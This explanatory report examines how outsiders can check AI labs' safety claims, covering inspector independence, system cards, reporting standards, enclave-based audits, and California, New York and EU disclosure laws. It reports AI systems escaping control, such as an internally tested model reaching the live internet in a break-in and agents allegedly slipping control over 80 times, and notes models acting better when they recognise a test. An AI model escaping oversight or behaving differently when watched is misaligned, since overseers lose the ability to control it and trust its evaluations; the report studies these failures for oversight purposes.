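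An inspector that a lab doesn't pay can still depend on the lab for access. METR can't do much of its work without access, and a company that disliked a report could grant less of it next time. Personal ties matter too. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff from inspecting Anthropic.

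Labs also choose their inspectors. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Screening people for security is reasonable, but a lab could use that power to exclude its toughest critics. *Frontier AI Auditing* would limit this with standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and a body that oversees the auditors. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the inspected company would have to fund the audit.

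Assigning inspectors at random, as Gujarat did, would achieve less in AI for now because few organizations are qualified and many of them know the same people. Gujarat's practice of repeating a sample of an inspector's work would be easier to copy. A second team could rerun some of the first team's tests or check its account of a training log, although it couldn't verify a judgment such as whether a risk is "low" the way an engineer can verify a pollution reading.

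Control over publication varies by contract. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's contract forbids redacting a finding just because it is unfavorable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

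Both organizations can tell readers when these restrictions affect their conclusions, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers learn much more when they know that a company declined to confirm a particular finding than when a report gives no sign that anything is missing.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to make up for. OpenAI's most serious known accident, the Hugging Face break-in, began in an internal test, which is the kind of use the ban covers. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will have to rely on that committee to act on them.

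## Disclosure formats that would make safety work checkable

Most readers will never meet an inspector, so they need announcements that someone could check. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) called for AI developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that people can support or undermine with evidence. "Nobody can copy our strongest model's weights without a second person's approval" qualifies because a single counterexample would refute it, whereas nothing could prove "We take security seriously" false. The paper compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft makers because of the technologies, laws and institutions behind their safety publicity, not because of the publicity itself.

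"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) made ten recommendations, and progress has been uneven. Leading labs now attack their own models to find weaknesses, pay bounties for jailbreaks and admit some outside auditors. California requires them to report certain serious incidents, though not to the public. Secure hardware for checking claims has reached small trials. The most neglected recommendation may be that at least one lab measure in great detail the computing power used in a single project. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored zero for disclosing compute in the 2025 Transparency Index. Labs have mostly adopted the measures that also help them find flaws in their products, whereas compute figures would mainly help outsiders, including competitors.

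### System cards

A system card describes a lab's tests and safeguards and commits the lab to specific results on a specific date. If the public can use the same model, outsiders can repeat some of the tests, but for tests of unreleased versions, readers have only the lab's word. Cards can also change. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) says Google may update its cards from time to time, so readers need dated versions to know what the company disclosed at launch.

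A card can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's card for its o3 model. On a test of troubleshooting in virology labs, o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version that asks for every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation, so this isn't evidence of deception. But someone who read only the card could easily have concluded that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one.

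Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 reported results on a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test measured memory or the ability to plan.

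### A standard for reporting tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to solve these problems with *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist they wrote after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with humans, and the conclusions.

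Perhaps the most useful criteria are whether a lab says which results would show that a model has a dangerous ability and which would show that it doesn't, and whether it decided this in advance. A lab that publishes this before testing can't easily explain away a bad score.

Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to the three cards above, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria they compared, 16 were met at least partly by at least one card, including 8 that were met in full. Labs could therefore improve their cards a lot just by copying each other's best practices. The Gemini card met no more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to any one test. None of the three cards gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or conditions that would disprove its conclusions.

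These cards are more than a year old, but incomplete reporting is still common. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a database of published benchmark results, found that 78% of results omit at least one detail of the test setup. The database covers benchmarks in general, so the figure for safety tests alone could be higher or lower.

Publishing some details would help people build weapons. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the lab show these details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the card.

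The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a lab could meet it in full by thoroughly reporting a test that was far too easy. The first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It leaves out attacks by human testers and experiments on whether a model helps people do something dangerous.

### Risk reports and safety cases

Unlike a system card, which accompanies a release, a periodic risk report comes out on a schedule, so it can cover models that a lab uses only internally. OpenAI's worst known accident began with such a model. A series of reports also lets readers compare ratings over time and notice changes, such as Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" risk.

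The main weakness of a risk report is that its most important claim is usually a judgment. A rating of "low risk", for example, depends on thresholds the lab chose and evidence it may have redacted. A report would be easier to check if it listed the assumptions behind each rating and what had changed since the last report.

California legislators considered making labs publish their assessments of risk from internal use. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they changed the bill so that labs only have to give the state confidential summaries. The National Law Review reports that labs must send these every three months. Officials may learn a good deal from the summaries, but engineers outside the lab can't read them.

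A safety case sets out a lab's argument step by step. Suppose a lab wants to train a model with dangerous hacking skills and argues that the model can't harm outside computers. It could support this with three claims: the network blocks the model from the internet, monitoring would detect an escape, and staff could shut the model down in time. It would then give evidence for each claim, such as results of simulated attacks, detection rates and times from shutdown drills.

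A safety case with explicit assumptions shows critics exactly what has to be true for its argument to hold. It also makes accidents more informative, because the lab can identify which assumption failed. After its September accident, OpenAI could say that an assumption in its safety case was wrong, because the model could reach the live internet.

Even a neat argument can leave out a connection between the defenses. If each of the three defenses fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if the network filter and the monitoring run on the same server, so that whatever breaks one breaks the other, all three will fail together one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Readers therefore need evidence that the defenses are independent, as well as evidence that each one works.

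### A proposal for reproducible safety claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais et al., May 2026) proposes stricter rules for papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper argues that in most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a claim matters more, but that in AI safety they often disclose less, which it calls an "evidential inversion".

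Researchers typically publish the code, the model and a fixed set of test images with an ordinary image-recognition result. If they report that a model gave outside testers no dangerous help with weapons, they usually publish a prose summary, and almost never the procedure or the reason for the threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues base this comparison on their own assessment of a few types of claim, not on a count of papers, but it fits what Reed and colleagues found in the cards.

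The inversion doesn't by itself show that labs are hiding bad results, because even honest labs would disclose less about their most serious claims. Those claims concern the most dangerous abilities, and the tests for those abilities are often dangerous to publish.

Under the proposal, authors would list every claim that a powerful model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. They would state which version of the model they tested, under what conditions and with what uncertainty. They would then choose a level of disclosure for each claim:

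- **Public.** The authors release everything needed to repeat the test. This is the default, and the claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled.** Publication would be dangerous, so a confidential panel examines the material and publishes a statement on whether it is adequate. The claim gets strong but qualified weight.
- **Restricted.** The authors can't show the material even to a panel. They may mention the claim as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

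In an invented example from the proposal, a company trains a model to refuse questions about weapons. Refusals on a public test rise from 71% to 94%, which anyone can check. The company also claims that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, and a panel would have to examine that claim. Finally, it reports 90 days of use without an escalation in incidents, but it can't share the records, so the report can't justify a release.

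A lab that can't show its evidence should make a smaller claim. Instead of saying "Our model is below the danger threshold", it could say "Our own testers got no dangerous help from the model, in tests we can't show anyone". The second statement is less reassuring, but readers can see from it how much the evidence supports.

Labs could simply publish elsewhere, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that labs want the prestige of peer review. That is true for research papers, but labs publish system cards, risk reports and announcements of delays on their own websites, where a conference has no power over them. The panel would also start with only five to seven people and handle at most five papers a year. Labs could adopt the three levels in their system cards without waiting for NeurIPS, though nobody would then stop them from choosing a level that made them look good.

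### Attestable audits

A panel has to see the secret material, and the lab has to trust the panel. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way for a lab and an auditor to run a test together even if neither trusts the other. It uses a secure enclave, a shielded part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read or change what happens inside. The audit works like this:

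1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running.
3. The lab and the auditor each check that statement. The lab then encrypts its model, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send them in.
4. The enclave decrypts the model and the test, runs the test, and outputs a single overall result.
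5. The chip signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the exact model, code and questions. The enclave publishes this in a public log.
6. If the lab also runs its public service in an enclave, the service can check that it has loaded the model from the audit, and users can get a signed statement with each answer.

The lab never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the model. Readers can check the signature without trusting the lab or the auditor.

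Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B, and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. It was slow, and processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Using the enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU. The summary of the work gives a ratio of 21.7, but that is for ordinary processors without the enclave. They expect enclaves that work with GPUs to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

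*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a similar system that did run on GPUs. In August 2026, Google announced that outside evaluators had tested one of its models without seeing its weights, while Google couldn't see their prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators were AVERI, which studies AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used only public material, including GPT-2.

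These trials show that the method can work with a company's real secrets, but not yet that it can work with a lab's strongest model. Flash-Lite was a small model, and its model card was already more than a year old. Google's announcement described the method but gave no scores. The enclaves also ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators had to trust Google's security technology.

Even a perfect signature leaves several things unproven:

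- **Whether the test is any good.** The chip will sign the result of a worthless test too. If the questions are secret, the public has to rely on the auditor and the regulator to judge them.
- **Whether customers get the same model.** A lab could submit a cautious model and sell a different one. The sixth step prevents this, but only if the lab runs its whole service in enclaves, which would be expensive. The signature also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model unless the lab includes them.
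- **Whether the model behaves the same way outside tests.** A model that recognizes a test can still behave unusually well in it.
- **Whether the hardware is secure.** Readers have to trust its maker, and researchers have broken enclaves before. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks it is still unclear whether the security assumptions are acceptable for this kind of use.

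A smaller problem is that Schnabl's prototype had to test a compressed copy of the model, which answered 51.4% of the questions on one benchmark correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version. If compression also weakens a dangerous ability, testing the copy would make the full model look safer than it is. Another practical obstacle, according to *Cove* (2026), is that existing systems need a custom procedure for each kind of audit.

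Attestable audits work best for narrow claims about a finished model, such as "this version refused 94% of these requests". They can't show why a lab delayed a training run or whether its staff felt free to object.

### Numbers that labs could publish

Labs could also publish figures on how much effort they put into safety. The table lists four that readers would find useful and the easiest way to distort each one.

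| Figure | What it would tell readers | How a lab could distort it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of compute spent on safety | How much of a scarce resource safety gets | Count product work as safety | Fixed categories and the company's total compute |
| Staff working on safety | Whether the effort grows with the company | Relabel security or product engineers | Full-time equivalents for each team, every quarter |
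| Safety tests failed before release | Whether the tests are hard enough to fail | Drop hard tests or add easy ones | A list of tests published in advance |
| Releases delayed for safety | How much revenue the lab gives up | Set unrealistic dates, then miss them | Planned dates that the lab gives an auditor in advance |

The share of compute a lab reports spending on safety depends heavily on what it counts as safety work. Suppose a lab uses 1,000 units of compute, including 30 on research into controlling its models, 20 on monitoring and 150 on training its chatbot to follow instructions. Its safety share is 5% if it excludes the chatbot training and 20% if it includes it. Both figures are defensible, and readers could choose between them if the lab published all three amounts and the total.

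The number of failed tests is the hardest of the four to interpret. A lab that reports no failures may have a very safe model or very easy tests. A rising number could mean the models are getting worse or the testers are getting better. The number is more useful if the lab explains what it did about each failure.

Labs are reluctant to publish some of these figures because competitors could use them to estimate budgets and plans. A six-month delay would make the figures much less useful to competitors but only slightly less useful to readers checking whether a lab keeps its promises. An auditor could also confirm a range, such as "between 5% and 10% of compute", without revealing the total.

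### Perplexity as a yardstick

Labs could also publish their models' perplexity, a version of the pretraining loss that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026. If labs ever agreed to limit how capable their models become, they could define the limit in terms of perplexity.

If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct tokens probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

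A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. Perplexity is attractive because it is precise, takes little compute to measure, and does not depend on anyone's opinion about which tasks matter.

But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. A lab could keep its pretrained model just within the limit and then make it far more capable through reinforcement learning, and the perplexity figure would not reflect the gain.

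One simple way to game the measure is to change how the model divides text into tokens. If a text of 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 4, the same text split into 500 longer tokens would have a perplexity of 16, even if the model predicted it equally well. Labs could prevent this by agreeing to measure predictions per character. A harder problem is that a lab trying to stay within a limit has a reason to make its model look worse. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 50%, and the lab moves half of that probability to many unlikely tokens, the perplexity doubles from 2 to 4. The correct token can still be the model's first choice every time, so the model may be just as useful.

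An attestable audit could prove that a certain model had a perplexity of 4, but not that the lab had submitted its strongest model or tried to get the best result. Perplexity alone is therefore a poor basis for a limit. The figures are still worth publishing, because regular reports give outsiders a record to compare with a lab's claims about slowing down. The figures become less reliable once the lab has something to gain from a particular number.

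### What the law punishes

Disclosure is more credible when a lab can be punished for lying. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Mayer Brown, 2025). It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a lab isn't punished for sincerely and reasonably claiming that a safeguard works when it doesn't.

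California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. If a lab had a one in ten chance of being caught in a lie, the expected fine for a single violation would be at most $100,000. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws would cost it more.

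New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Violations, including false statements, can bring fines of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, it can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving regulators misleading information. A lab with $40 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.2 billion. Companies can show that they comply with the act by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits developers of the most capable models to send regulators a safety framework and a report on each model. The public sees much less of this material than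 regulators do.

#### Early enforcement

Critics quickly tried to use SB 53 against OpenAI. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused the company of violating the law with a new model, and OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a document it promised, which is probably why a small organization could make this complaint without inside information.

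Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in. The law's definition of a serious incident includes losing control of a model if this causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt in the break-in. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators had deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause harm. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California will have to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

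The California attorney general investigated the break-in anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued on November 16. The caption of the attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws instead of SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, and that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

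No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, it shows how much a subpoena can add to what a company publishes. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of responding mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, which, if true, shows the limits of a subpoena. Florida had sued OpenAI in June under its own consumer protection law. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

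Penalties for false statements encourage labs to be vague. A lab's lawyers will prefer "we are taking the time we need" to "we delayed training by six weeks", because nobody can prove the first statement false. Laws that punish false statements work better if they also require labs to disclose specifics, such as dates, test results and the reasons for a decision.

#### Whistleblowers

SB 53 also forbids companies from retaliating against employees who report safety concerns. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report problems and keep whoever reports one informed, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Every year, companies must notify employees who assess, manage or address the risk of serious incidents of these rights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

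The bill's whistleblower protections may not cover the people most likely to notice a fake training delay. An engineer who schedules work in a data center would see a secret run, but might not count as someone who manages the risk of serious incidents, and so might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. The law mainly protects reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, so it may not protect a conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR.

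The EU code commits companies not to retaliate against workers who take safety concerns to regulators, and the EU's general whistleblower rules also cover violations of the AI Act. These protections make silence from staff more informative only if employees know about them and believe they work. A lab could help by publishing how many internal safety reports it received each year and how many led to changes.

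### Checking a six-week delay

The table illustrates how the formats could work together for the claim "we delayed training by six weeks to improve security". No lab has published all of the evidence in the table.

| Evidence | Who could check it | What the lab could fake | What secrecy it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training schedule from before the decision | An inspector, or anyone if the lab published a hash of it at the time | An early start date that it never expected to meet | Future plans, if it publishes the schedule |
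| Records of what its chips did during the six weeks | An inspector with access to every data center | A run under another name or on rented chips | Total compute and current projects, but only to the inspector |
| Messages and minutes about the decision | An inspector, or a court with a subpoena | Minutes written to be read by outsiders | Business strategy and employees' privacy |
| A list of security repairs, ranked by severity | An outside security company | A large number of trivial repairs | Little, if it leaves out holes that are still open |
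| Simulated attacks before and after the delay | The outside team that carries them out | A weak team or an easy target | Details that could help real attackers |
| Conditions for restarting, published at the beginning | Anyone | Conditions that it already meets | Very little |

The schedule and chip records would show whether the delay happened. The messages would give some evidence of why, and the simulated attacks would show whether security improved. No single document could do all three, so an announcement that only counts repairs doesn't answer the most disputed questions.

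The schedule is the easiest item to manipulate. A lab could prepare three schedules, with start dates in November, December and January, publish a hash of each, and later reveal the one that made the delay look longest. An auditor could prevent this by accepting only one schedule for each model. The lab's past delays would also help the auditor estimate how much of a delay was due to safety. If its last five training runs had started an average of four weeks late for ordinary reasons, safety would probably account for only about two weeks of a six-week delay.

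The restart conditions are the most worthwhile to disclose, because anyone can read them and they reveal almost nothing to competitors. They would need to be specific, for example "an outside team fails to reach the model's weights in three weeks of trying". Readers could then see whether the lab restarted because it met the condition or because the six-week pause was over.

A lab can keep most of its secrets if an inspector reads the documents and publishes only the conclusion. The conclusion could be as short as "the planned start was November 23, and no run of this size took place before January 4" (the dates here are invented). Competitors would learn very little from such a statement beyond what the lab had already announced.
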